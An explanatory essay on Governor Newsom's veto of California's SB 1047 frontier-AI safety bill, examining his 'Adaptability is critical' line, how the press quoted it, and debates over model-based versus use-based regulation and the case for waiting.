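# Gavin Newsom's line "Adaptability is critical" in the SB 1047 veto message

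## What did Newsom write, and which bill was he rejecting?

In his veto message of September 29, 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom wrote, "Adaptability is critical as we race to regulate a technology still in its infancy" (Newsom, 2024). He was rejecting Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), an AI safety bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the most expensive AI models. Its author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco.

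Both houses of the Legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August. Under the *California Constitution*, the governor vetoes a bill by returning it with objections to the house where it began, so Newsom addressed his letter to the Senate. He acted a day before the September 30 deadline, after which the bill would have become law without his signature. The Legislature could still have enacted the bill with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it did not take that step, which the Los Angeles Times called unusual in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

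### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a compute threshold) and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The bill also applied to a company that fine-tuned, or further trained, someone else's covered model, if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The definition did not depend on what the model was for.

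The developer's duties centered on "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, and other harms of comparable gravity. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

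Before training began, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut down every copy under its control, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to describe a testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and show the full one to the state Attorney General on request. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill would have barred the developer from releasing the model. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General.

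The Attorney General could sue over violations and seek damages and court orders. If a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, those maximums would be roughly $10 million and $30 million.

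The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside the state's Government Operations Agency, with five members chosen by the governor. (A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time.) In the veto message, Newsom described the board's job as overseeing "the development of these models". The bill gave it the narrower job of approving the agency's regulations and guidance, including yearly updates to the compute threshold.

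The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* names the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the bill's backers. Elon Musk also backed it, as did, more cautiously, the AI company Anthropic (2024), which told Newsom that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs". CalMatters (2024) listed Google, Meta, OpenAI, the startup incubator Y Combinator and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li among the opponents, and the Los Angeles Times added several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi.

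### The veto message in order

Newsom began by describing the bill and the industry. He wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and that he took "seriously the responsibility to regulate this industry". He also mentioned the other AI bills the Legislature had sent him that year, on matters such as deepfakes and online privacy.

He then said it was "key to the debate" whether the threshold for regulation should depend on what a model cost and how much computation went into it, or on "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors." This is close to a standard distinction in AI policy between model-based regulation, which covers a model because of its size or capability, whatever people do with it, and use-based regulation, which covers particular uses, such as medical or hiring decisions. But Newsom's contrast was a little unfair to the bill, because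 its drafters were using compute and cost as a stand-in for risk. He went on to argue that they were a poor stand-in.

Newsom first objected that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could miss dangerous ones and give the public "a false sense of security". Smaller, specialized models, he wrote, "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". The "may" is important because he named no such model and cited no evidence that one was coming. The same sentence ends with a phrase about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", which grammatically applies to the smaller models but must refer to a drawback of the bill.

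The adaptability sentence opens the next paragraph, followed by a short sentence about the need for "a delicate balance". Newsom then made his second complaint, that SB 1047 did not consider whether a system "is deployed in high-risk environments", makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. He wrote that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

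Newsom's description is accurate about which models the bill covered, but less helpful about what their developers would have had to look for. The duties applied however a covered model was used, so one that only summarized emails would still have needed a protocol, a yearly audit and a means of shutting it down. The tests and safeguards, however, dealt with critical harm, and the bill set no standards for ordinary tasks like summarizing emails.

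The sentence about adaptability links a complaint that the bill covered too few systems with a complaint that it covered too many uses of the ones it did reach. Neither complaint concerns how hard the law would have been to amend. A coalition of business groups had already combined the two in an August letter to legislators, the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), which objected that the bill equated size with risk and was therefore "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow". *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), a scholarly survey, likewise attributes the veto to Newsom's opposition to standards based solely on model size and computing resources.

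Newsom never defined "adaptability". Given the surrounding sentences, the most natural reading is that rules should fit the risk of the particular system and the setting in which people use it. The phrase "still in its infancy" also suggests that rules should be able to change as the technology develops. He may well have meant both. He wrote "As we race to regulate", which treats regulation as already under way and includes him among the people doing it, so the sentence does not question whether to regulate at all.

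In the next paragraph of the message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", that there should be "proactive guardrails", and that consequences for bad actors must be "clear and enforceable". SB 1047 contained a safety protocol and penalties, so a reader of the bill might reasonably wonder what Newsom still disagreed with.

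Newsom replied that regulation should be based on evidence. He would not settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not explain the phrase, but it presumably means a study of how fast AI systems are gaining abilities and what risks come with them. He ended the paragraph by asking that any framework "keep pace with the technology itself", which reflects the second sense of adaptability, change over time.

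Newsom also disagreed with people who held that there was no problem to solve or that California had no part in solving it. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, so long as it rested on "empirical evidence and science". He gave two examples of such work. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body, was developing guidance on national security risks, and state agencies were studying threats to California's critical infrastructure under his executive order of September 2023. He said this kind of work had led to more than a dozen AI bills that he had signed in the previous 30 days. He closed by committing to keep working with the Legislature, federal partners and outside experts on a path forward, "including legislation and regulation".

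### The press release of the same day

The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), a press release mostly about other things, announced the veto and described SB 1047 as falling short of "a flexible, comprehensive solution" to potentially catastrophic risks. "Comprehensive" matches the veto message's worry about smaller models fairly well, and "flexible" matches its wish for rules that keep pace. The release also included a new quotation from Newsom, who promised to work "thoughtfully — and swiftly" toward a solution "adaptable to this fast-moving technology". This wording makes it clearer than the veto message does that the solution must adapt to changes in the technology.

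When Newsom's staff quoted the veto message, they chose the passage about high-risk environments and basic functions and left out the adaptability sentence, which comes two sentences earlier. This is weak evidence about what Newsom meant, but it suggests that his office saw the complaint about deployment as the main reason for the veto.

In the release, Newsom's office also named three people he had asked to help lead the work on "workable guardrails": Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their task included an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, their capabilities and their risks, which was the closest Newsom's office came to a definition that day. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) came out of this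 work and has a section on how far the technology had moved since the veto. That section describes rapid gains in capability within months, many of them from giving models more computing power while they run, in addition to the power used to train them.

### Statutes, regulations and the rest

The message ends on "legislation and regulation", which are different things in California. The California Office of Administrative Law's *What is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA)?* explains that the Legislature or voters enact statutes, while agencies adopt regulations. Agencies can do so only under authority from a statute or the state constitution. SB 1047 would have been a statute, and to change most statutes, legislators must pass another bill and put it before the governor.

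An agency regulation is also binding. The California Office of Administrative Law's *Rulemaking Process* describes it as a general rule that an agency adopts "to implement, interpret, or make specific" the law it administers. The agency can revise it without a new vote of the Legislature, but can rarely do so quickly. It must ordinarily give public notice and take comments, after which the Office of Administrative Law generally has 30 working days to approve or reject the result. The rules that the Government Operations Agency was to write under SB 1047 would have been regulations of this kind.

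Non-statutory governance covers attempts to steer AI without new legislation, through voluntary commitments, technical standards, official guidance and executive orders. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) discusses two American examples, the promises AI companies made to the White House in 2023 and the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk framework. Much of this is soft law, which nobody can enforce in court. Soft law has grown much faster than binding law, according to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026). A legislature or agency can make a technical standard compulsory by writing it into law. Soft law is also the usual form outside the two leading AI countries. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) looked at rules bearing on general-purpose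 AI in the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions, and found only 22 percent of the provisions in binding law.

Executive orders bind the agencies that a governor directs, but they cannot make law for everyone else. SCOCAblog's *The Governor's Powers Under the Emergency Services Act* explains that California's constitution gives legislative power to the Legislature, and that executive officers cannot exercise it without some constitutional justification. In September 2026, Newsom used an executive order to pursue part of the bill he had vetoed, directing state agencies to draft AI safety rules that include a "kill switch" of the sort in SB 1047 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). For any such rule to bind AI companies as a regulation, the agency that adopts it will need authority from a statute or the constitution, because the governor's order cannot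 supply it.

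## How was the line quoted, and does it argue against passing laws?

Newsom's sentence about adaptability attracted little attention at the time. None of 15 news reports from the ten days after the veto quoted it, though all of them quoted other parts of his message.

| Passage in the veto message | Reports that quoted it, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| "applies stringent standards to even the most basic functions" | 11 |
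| "false sense of security" | 6 |
| "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" | 4 |
| "keep pace with the technology itself" | 1 |
| "Adaptability is critical" | 0 |

The most quoted passage was also the easiest to find, because Newsom's staff had put it in their press release. Five of the reports quoted only parts of the message that were also in the release. These were ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*, an Associated Press story; Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*; Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*; a report in CFO Dive; and Brice's (2024) report for Fortune, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*.

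The other ten contain words found only in the message, so convenience does not explain them. The phrase "false sense of security" appears in the Los Angeles Times, KQED's *California Blinks*, Courthouse News' *California governor vetoes high-profile AI regulation bill*, GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill* and Crouse's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* (2024) for TechRepublic. Michigan Public's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill that divided Silicon Valley*, an NPR story, includes the warning about smaller models. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024) includes Newsom's remark that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and the Washington Examiner's *Newsom vetos 'well-intentioned' AI safety bill* (2024) includes his demand for enforceable consequences. Gluck's *California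 Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024) for Lawfare quotes the phrase "California-only approach".

Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* has the longest extracts, including the sentence about keeping pace with the technology. None of the 15 came closer to quoting the adaptability line. Other outlets may have quoted it, and at least one newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, included it when reprinting the message, but it would be wrong to call the line widely quoted.

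### What the paraphrases added

Readers were more likely to see the idea of flexibility in a paraphrase. Courthouse News reported that Newsom said the bill "fell short of a flexible, comprehensive solution". Those words come from the press release, where his staff wrote them in the third person. Newsom never called the bill inflexible in the veto message. Crouse used the same phrase and correctly credited it to the governor's office.

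The Associated Press story on ABC News has Newsom saying that the bill could have hurt the industry "by establishing rigid requirements". The word "rigid" appears in neither the message nor the release. The reporter may have been thinking of "stringent standards", or of Newsom's comment at a conference earlier that month that the bill could have "a chilling effect". But how strict a standard is doesn't determine how hard it is to change.

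Brice wrote that Newsom had called for a future bill that "focuses only on AI deployed in high-risk environments". Newsom had complained that SB 1047 ignored where people use AI systems, which is not the same as asking for a bill that considers only that.

The law firms were more careful, though they also added things. Linklaters wrote that Newsom stressed "a delicate balance" in regulating a technology still in its infancy, which combines two of his sentences and drops adaptability from the first. The firm described the balance as one between protecting the public and realizing the promise of AI. Newsom paired those aims at the end of his message, but he did not specify the two sides of the balance when he used the phrase. Law360's news item *California Governor Vetoes Artificial Intelligence Model Oversight Legislation* (2024) also paraphrased the "delicate balance" line, but replaced the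 infant technology with a "growing industry", which makes Newsom sound more worried about business than he does in the original.

Lawyers at Winston & Strawn came closest to treating the line as a criticism of the bill. In Law360's *California's AI Safety Bill Veto* (2024), they wrote that Newsom's critique pointed to structural flaws in SB 1047, "such as its lack of adaptability". Newsom did not say that the bill lacked adaptability, and his next complaint was about deployment. The inference is natural, though, because a governor who says adaptability is critical while vetoing a bill presumably thinks the bill lacks it. The lawyers also suggested that a more flexible bill might rely on public-private partnerships to develop best practices "rather than imposing unilateral mandates", but Newsom did not propose anything like this in the message.

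*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a student Note in the Washington University Law Review, makes a much longer case for adaptable rules, but it draws on history and never quotes Newsom's line. It describes Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which limited self-propelled vehicles to four miles per hour on open roads and two in towns, and required a person with a red flag to walk ahead. Parliament wrote these restrictions for steam engines weighing up to fourteen tons, but they later applied to motor cars weighing about one ton. Parliament raised the limit to fourteen miles per hour in 1896.

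The Note's other main example, the American steamboat law of 1838, gives less support to a plea for flexibility. The law failed partly because Congress left each inspector to decide what counted as "safe". Congress wrote detailed standards in 1852 and created a central inspection service with power to make rules in 1871. The Note accordingly faults SB 1047 for leaving technical details to a state agency, although this is the usual way to keep a statute adaptable. The remedy in both histories was a better statute, so neither offers much support for avoiding legislation.

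The Note also lists "regulatory fragmentation and the need for federal coordination" among the veto's concerns. Newsom did write of working with federal partners, but he didn't complain about fragmentation and said that a California-only approach might be warranted. He had made the fragmentation argument the day before, Courthouse News reported, when he vetoed another of Wiener's bills, on speed warnings in cars, partly on the grounds that California-specific rules would create a patchwork and undermine the federal framework.

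### The case for restraint

Some commentators read the veto as an argument for doing less. The best example is Adam Thierer's *California Rejects AI Regulatory Extremism*, which the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published the day after the veto. A colleague of Thierer's quoted him approvingly in The American Spectator's *Newsom Intelligently Wields Veto Pen*.

Thierer's central principle is that regulation should address what AI systems do in the world and leave their underlying capabilities alone. He argued that government can already do this, because the Federal Aviation Administration, the Food and Drug Administration and the highway safety agency regulate AI in their own fields, and people who suffer harm can sue. He concluded that "humility and forbearance are wise policy virtues" for a technology changing this quickly. He then quoted Newsom's sentence about keeping pace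 and called it another reason to prefer "targeted, iterative policy responses" to sweeping measures like SB 1047.

Bailey (2024) took a milder view in *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047*, published by the American Enterprise Institute. He saw the veto as "a cautious approach to regulating a new technology" that could lead to more pragmatic safety policies.

This reading has some support. Newsom's demand for an "empirical trajectory analysis" implies some waiting. His phrase about infancy also resembles one used by eight California Democrats in Congress, who urged him in August to veto the bill. According to Roll Call, they wrote that the methods for understanding and reducing AI's safety risks were "still in their infancy". If nobody yet knows how to test a model for danger, a law that requires such a test may be premature.

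The federal guidance and state risk studies that Newsom praised in the message were also non-statutory. The state studies were based on his 2023 executive order, which was mainly about the state's own conduct. *Governor Newsom Signs Executive Order to Prepare California* (California Governor's Office, 2023) described the order's aim as a deliberate process for evaluating and deploying AI "within state government".

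### Why the message does not support it

In support of expert-led policy, Thierer quoted Newsom's words about risk management practices "rooted in science and fact" but left out the next sentence, in which Newsom wrote that "endeavors like these" had led to more than a dozen bills, which he had signed. Newsom therefore presents guidance and study as preparation for legislation. The "keep pace" sentence does not argue for holding off on regulation either, since its subject is "any framework for effectively regulating" AI.

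Newsom also wanted "severe consequences for bad actors" to be "clear and enforceable". Voluntary commitments and executive orders could not impose those consequences on private companies, so he needed a statute, or an agency regulation authorized by one. He ended by promising a path forward "including legislation and regulation", and his office's press release said he would work with the Legislature on the matter in its next session.

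Newsom showed a preference for regulation over new statutes in another veto the same weekend. He rejected a bill that would have required a human operator in heavy self-driving trucks. His reason, according to Courthouse News, was that the Department of Motor Vehicles had already created a framework and was drafting regulations. Frontier models had no comparable framework or pending regulations, and Newsom did not claim that they did.

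Newsom's complaint about deployment also counts against R Street's position. A legislature that acted on it might write a law for high-risk uses, as Colorado had done in May 2024 for AI systems that could discriminate. Thierer disliked that approach too, and warned that laws like Colorado's raised many of the same concerns about innovation and competition.

Most people who wrote about the veto at the time expected more legislation. KQED said Newsom was "not averse to regulating AI companies", and the Washington Examiner reported that he had vowed to keep working on a law. The law firm Crowell & Moring titled its note *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open*. Winston & Strawn's lawyers talked about partnerships but still told companies to prepare for broader legislation in 2025.

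### The bills Newsom signed

The Office of the Governor of California announced that Newsom had signed 17 bills on generative AI in the previous 30 days, but the list in the same release has 18, the number the Winston & Strawn lawyers also gave. Most of these bills placed duties on private companies or individuals. Health insurers, for instance, would have to base AI-assisted decisions about care on the patient's own circumstances, and large online platforms would have to remove or label certain deceptive election content.

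Two of the bills applied to AI developers more generally. AB 2013 required them to publish information about their training data. SB 942 required the makers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to offer tools for detecting AI-made content, with fines that Linklaters put at up to $5,000 per violation. Neither depends on whether a system is used in a risky setting, so Newsom did not always insist on use-based regulation. He considered AI to be in its infancy, but his signing all of these bills suggests he did not think it was too young for statutes.

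But none of them set safety duties for frontier models. A defender of the restraint reading could therefore argue more narrowly that Newsom accepted statutes for known harms such as deepfakes but preferred study and guidance for catastrophic ones. That claim is harder to dismiss, and SB 896, which he signed on the day of the veto, seems at first to support it.

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, which would have made AI developers guard against mass casualties, Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 896* (2024). It required the state's Office of Emergency Services to analyze threats that generative AI could pose to critical infrastructure, including threats of mass casualties, and to send the Legislature a summary every year. It also required state agencies to tell people when AI had generated a message to them about government services or benefits. All of these duties fell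 on the state rather than on AI developers.

But by signing SB 896, Newsom also turned non-statutory governance into a statute. In his *SB 896 Signing Message*, he wrote that the bill "codifies several important aspects" of his 2023 executive order. Officials were already working with frontier model companies on risks to the energy system under that order, and he now told them to look at water and then communications. The act also provides for some adaptability. The Department of Technology must update its report on the state's use of AI "as needed, to respond to significant developments", and the risk analysis can include recommendations that reflect changes in the technology. In the act's findings, the Legislature treated the speed of AI development as a reason for "proactive guardrails", the same phrase Newsom used in the veto message.

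The narrower claim describes what Newsom did that day fairly well, but it does not fit what he wrote, because his remarks about enforceable consequences and a California-only approach were about catastrophic and national security risks. The wording of the message cannot show whether he meant those remarks. Mowshowitz did not believe for a moment that Newsom had really found SB 1047 "insufficiently comprehensive".

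### What the veto did

Newsom argued for adaptable law in the message, but the immediate effect of his veto was to leave California with no law on frontier-model safety. In October, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), whose president was one of the three experts Newsom had just recruited, noted that many companies had agreed to test their models before release but that no law required them to. The bill's supporters had told the Associated Press that SB 1047 would have made such commitments compulsory.

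Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after the veto (California Governor's Office, 2025). The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). For the fifteen months between the veto and that date, frontier developers in California were in roughly the position that R Street had recommended, although Newsom had said that safety protocols "must be adopted".

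## How did the bill's supporters and opponents respond to the reasoning?

Most people who responded to the veto argued with Newsom's message as a whole, and almost none discussed the sentence about adaptability. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported SB 1047, reprinted the message and answered it paragraph by paragraph. In the paragraph that opens with the adaptability sentence, he replied only to what came after that sentence. Scott Wiener and the bill's sponsors did not mention it in their statements either.

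Rohit Krishnan came closest to addressing the line. In his newsletter, Strange Loop Canon, he quoted it with the surrounding passages and commented in one line that Newsom was worried about regulating "general capabilities vs usage", not about premature regulation ("which regulator would!"). If Krishnan is right, the technology's infancy matters little to Newsom's argument, because a governor could make the same complaint about rules for a mature technology.

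### Did Newsom mean it?

In a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener said the veto message faulted SB 1047 because it "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He said he would have welcomed this input while there was still time to change the bill. He told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with Wiener's office as it moved through the Legislature, although Newsom had met with some of the bill's fiercest opponents, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

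Newsom did not have to negotiate over SB 1047, but he had negotiated over other bills. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that when he vetoed a bill on self-driving trucks that same weekend, he said he had offered several amendments that its backers did not accept. He did not say this about SB 1047. Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center who opposed the bill, partly defended people who had stayed out of negotiations. On a Lawfare podcast, Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues' *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (2024), he said the bill's backers had been unwilling to change its core provisions until the end. That might explain why some critics gave up, but it doesn't explain why a governor who thought the bill missed dangerous models would not say so until the veto.

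Critics also remembered Newsom's remarks at a Salesforce conference on September 17, twelve days before the veto. According to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024), he worried that SB 1047 could have a "chilling effect" on AI development. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said. He also said he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical.

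Newsom had warned that the bill would hurt "the little guy", as Mowshowitz put it, and then complained that it left the little guy alone. Mowshowitz thought these positions could not both be sincere. He argued that Newsom would have been more likely to veto a bill that also covered cheaper models. He suggested that Newsom's real reasons were some mixture of worry about the industry, industry lobbying, and presidential ambitions. He quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who asked whether "one single person in the state of California" believed the stated reason. She thought there were reasonable arguments against the bill, but that this wasn't one.

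Some of the bill's opponents were almost as skeptical. Techdirt's *Gavin Newsom Vetoes Terrible AI Bill 1047, But Brace For Something Worse* accused Newsom of trying to "PR his way through the decision" when he could simply have said it was a bad bill. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who feared that SB 1047 would in effect ban advanced open-source AI, called the message "extremely puzzling" on the Lawfare podcast.

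Mowshowitz made the contradiction in the message look sharper than it is. Timothy B. Lee's *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* (Understanding AI, 2024) quotes Newsom's concern about a chilling effect "particularly in the open source community", meaning developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and modify it. The most prominent of these developers was Meta, a large company. A governor could consistently want Meta to keep publishing its models and also want rules for a hospital that uses a small one. The two complaints conflict only if the choice is between more regulation and less, and Newsom said the choice was about what to regulate.

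Mowshowitz also looked for signs that investors shared the fear of a chilling effect. On the day of Newsom's remark, the odds on the prediction market Polymarket that SB 1047 would become law fell from 46 to 20 percent, but technology stocks barely moved then or after the veto. This is decent evidence that investors did not expect the bill to harm companies like Nvidia much. It is weaker evidence about the bill's expected effect on open-source developers and startups, most of which have no share price.

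Ball took at least some of Newsom's words as sincere. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, he called the veto wise because the bill was "biting off more than it could chew", but he warned readers not to think that Newsom had given up on regulating AI. He quoted the passages about guardrails and a California-only approach as a plain statement of intent. Newsom's signing of SB 53 a year later suggests that Ball was right. Ball did not vouch for the rest of the message, and said on the podcast that it contained "a lot of contradictions". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly welcomed Newsom's interest in finding the right rules, which Mowshowitz attributed to diplomacy.

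The companies and politicians who had wanted a veto mostly thanked Newsom without discussing his reasoning. Google thanked him in a statement to Axios and said it looked forward to working with his AI initiative on "appropriate safeguards". OpenAI listed deepfakes, child safety and AI literacy, but not catastrophic risks, as issues it looked forward to working on with him and state lawmakers. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, thanked Newsom for enabling "small entrepreneurs and academia — not big tech — to dominate". This was an odd reading, because his message criticized the bill for leaving out smaller models. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, quoted by Mowshowitz, pointed out that the bill's drafters had exempted small models as a way of exempting small companies.

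### Models or uses

Newsom's argument about deployment can be assessed regardless of his motives, and several opponents of the bill had already been making it. The AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* that SB 1047 made the "fundamental mistake" of regulating technology instead of applications. The R Street Institute made much the same argument.

Lee gave the clearest version, asking readers to imagine a legislator in 1984 who worries that terrorists will use computer chips to detonate bombs and that creeps will use them to hide cameras in locker rooms. The legislator requires Intel and Motorola to test each new chip and certify that they took reasonable care to prevent such harms. Lee thought this would be a mistake because "safety is not a property of computer chips". The same image sensor can go into a phone or a spy camera, and the chip maker can't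 know which. He argued that an AI model is likewise a component that someone builds into a chatbot, a medical tool or a car. To judge the product's safety, a regulator needs to know who will use it, whether it can act in the physical world and whether a person oversees its decisions.

Mowshowitz replied that this gets the threat wrong. A sufficiently capable general model can be put to any use very quickly, so once a developer releases it, a rule about uses works only if everyone who has the model obeys, and hackers, terrorists and hostile governments will not. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can take the model back or switch off a stolen or modified copy. Only the developer can therefore prevent the harm without what Mowshowitz called "massive intrusions into everything", and it must act before release.

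He also denied that SB 1047 restricted basic functions. He said the bill required only that a model be safe to release, after which the developer was "in the clear". This slightly understates the bill's requirements, since the yearly audits and the duty to report safety incidents would have continued after release. But he was right that a use-based law, unlike SB 1047, would need rules for particular functions.

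Lee agreed with Mowshowitz that after a company publishes a model's weights, it can't stop other people from removing the safeguards. But Lee took this as a reason to oppose a safety rule for all large models, because such a rule would come close to forbidding open ones, and he thought that too great a loss. Their main disagreement was about how dangerous the models would become. If AI models are about as dangerous as computer chips, Lee's approach is clearly better. If a model could help a stranger make a biological weapon, a rule against that use adds almost nothing, because making biological weapons is already a serious crime. SB 1047 was mainly about harms of this second kind, so Newsom's examples of sensitive data and critical decision-making do not really address the argument for it.

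Ball found Newsom's worry about smaller models partly right because of OpenAI's o1 models, released about two weeks before the veto. OpenAI had trained them to work through a problem at length before answering, which uses more computing power for each question but does not require a larger model. Ball thought that o1 would probably have fallen outside SB 1047, though it led the field on benchmarks at the time. The smaller o1-mini also scored near the top in mathematics. Both results show that training compute was becoming a less reliable guide to what a model could do, though neither shows that o1 was dangerous.

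But this argument supports a better definition of dangerous models, and does not by itself support regulating uses. An early version of SB 1047 had such a definition. According to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, it covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one above the compute threshold. Political pressure led the bill's authors to remove that clause by the summer of 2024. Newsom was therefore criticizing a gap that they had created while trying to satisfy the bill's critics.

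### Who would bear the burden

Ball wanted neither a law regulating AI models nor one regulating their uses, at least in the forms on offer. Before the veto, in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, he objected to all regulation of models as opposed to people's conduct with them. After the veto, he was more worried about rules on uses, which Newsom seemed to prefer. SB 1047 would have applied to a handful of very large developers, whereas rules on uses apply to anyone who uses AI for a listed purpose.

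Ball noted that American officials count casinos and ballparks as "critical infrastructure", so a law confined to high-stakes settings might cover much of the economy. He also said that Newsom's 2023 executive order required would-be state contractors to report how they used generative AI. Ball compared this to asking a business to list all the ways it uses computers, and predicted that some firms would avoid AI to escape the paperwork. In Hyperdimensional's *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, he judged the use-based bills then heading for several state legislatures to be worse than SB 1047, because they would require risk assessments from many businesses outside the AI industry.

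Mowshowitz disagreed with Ball about SB 1047 but agreed with him completely on this point. He told the bill's opponents that they would regret defeating a law that did not apply to most of them. Lee conceded that rules for finished products "could easily wind up being stricter", but he considered how much to regulate a separate question from what to regulate.

On the podcast, Rozenshtein disagreed. He said lawyers who use AI to write briefs must still make sure that the cases they cite exist, and he thought regulators should work out the equivalent for dentists and everyone else, one field at a time. Ball answered by distinguishing use-based from "conduct-based" regulation, a distinction he admitted nobody else had adopted. In conduct-based regulation, lawmakers assume that existing law already covers most bad behavior, and add to it only when experience reveals a gap, as it had with malicious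 deepfakes. This is sensible for deepfakes, where lawmakers can learn from early cases, but much less comforting for mass casualties, because even the first case must be prevented.

### Is a young technology a reason to wait?

The California Chamber of Commerce, which had lobbied against SB 1047, applied Newsom's infancy metaphor to the regulation of AI rather than to the technology itself. In CalChamber's statement on the veto (2024), its president, Jennifer Barrera, said that the "work to properly regulate and harness" AI was "in its infancy". She expected new standards in 2025 and wanted computer scientists to help write them so that companies could comply.

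*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) made a more general case for delay four months later, without mentioning Newsom or SB 1047. Will Rinehart borrowed the idea of a "real option" from finance. A company that has the right to build a factory, but no obligation to, can wait for news about the market before it commits. That right is valuable in itself, and more so when the future is uncertain. Rinehart argued that regulators hold a similar option, since they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. He concluded that they should judge a new regulation by how it affects their freedom to choose later, as well as by its immediate benefits and costs.

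Rinehart's argument is also about flexibility, but it is nearly the opposite of Newsom's. Newsom wanted a framework that could keep pace with AI, while Rinehart thought governments should often let fast-moving technology get further ahead of regulation. He did not think this would leave AI ungoverned, since there were already more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to it, along with consumer protection and product recall powers.

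Waiting a year makes sense if what lawmakers learn is worth more than the harm a law would have prevented in that year. The case for waiting is weaker if the law is easy to amend, because the legislature then gives up little by passing it. It is also weaker when the harm is irreversible. A company that delays a factory can still build it later, but a legislature can't reverse a mass-casualty attack. Rinehart anticipated this objection and replied that for existential risks, "detection is more important than prevention". But detection requires testing, and SB 1047 would have made developers run tests and keep the records. A lawmaker who wanted to wait for better information therefore had some reason to support that part of the bill.

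Ball thought this argument had merit. On the podcast he said that people inside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta knew far more than he did about where AI was heading, and that the law should first reduce this gap. He favored transparency requirements for the leading companies, and perhaps audits and whistleblower protection. Otherwise he would let companies experiment with governing themselves, so that legislators could later write what worked into law.

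The bill's supporters did not trust the companies to police themselves in the meantime. Wiener said that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". Like Newsom, he cited the speed of AI development, but he concluded that California should act while it still had the chance. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, called the veto a "dangerous gamble" because catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly".

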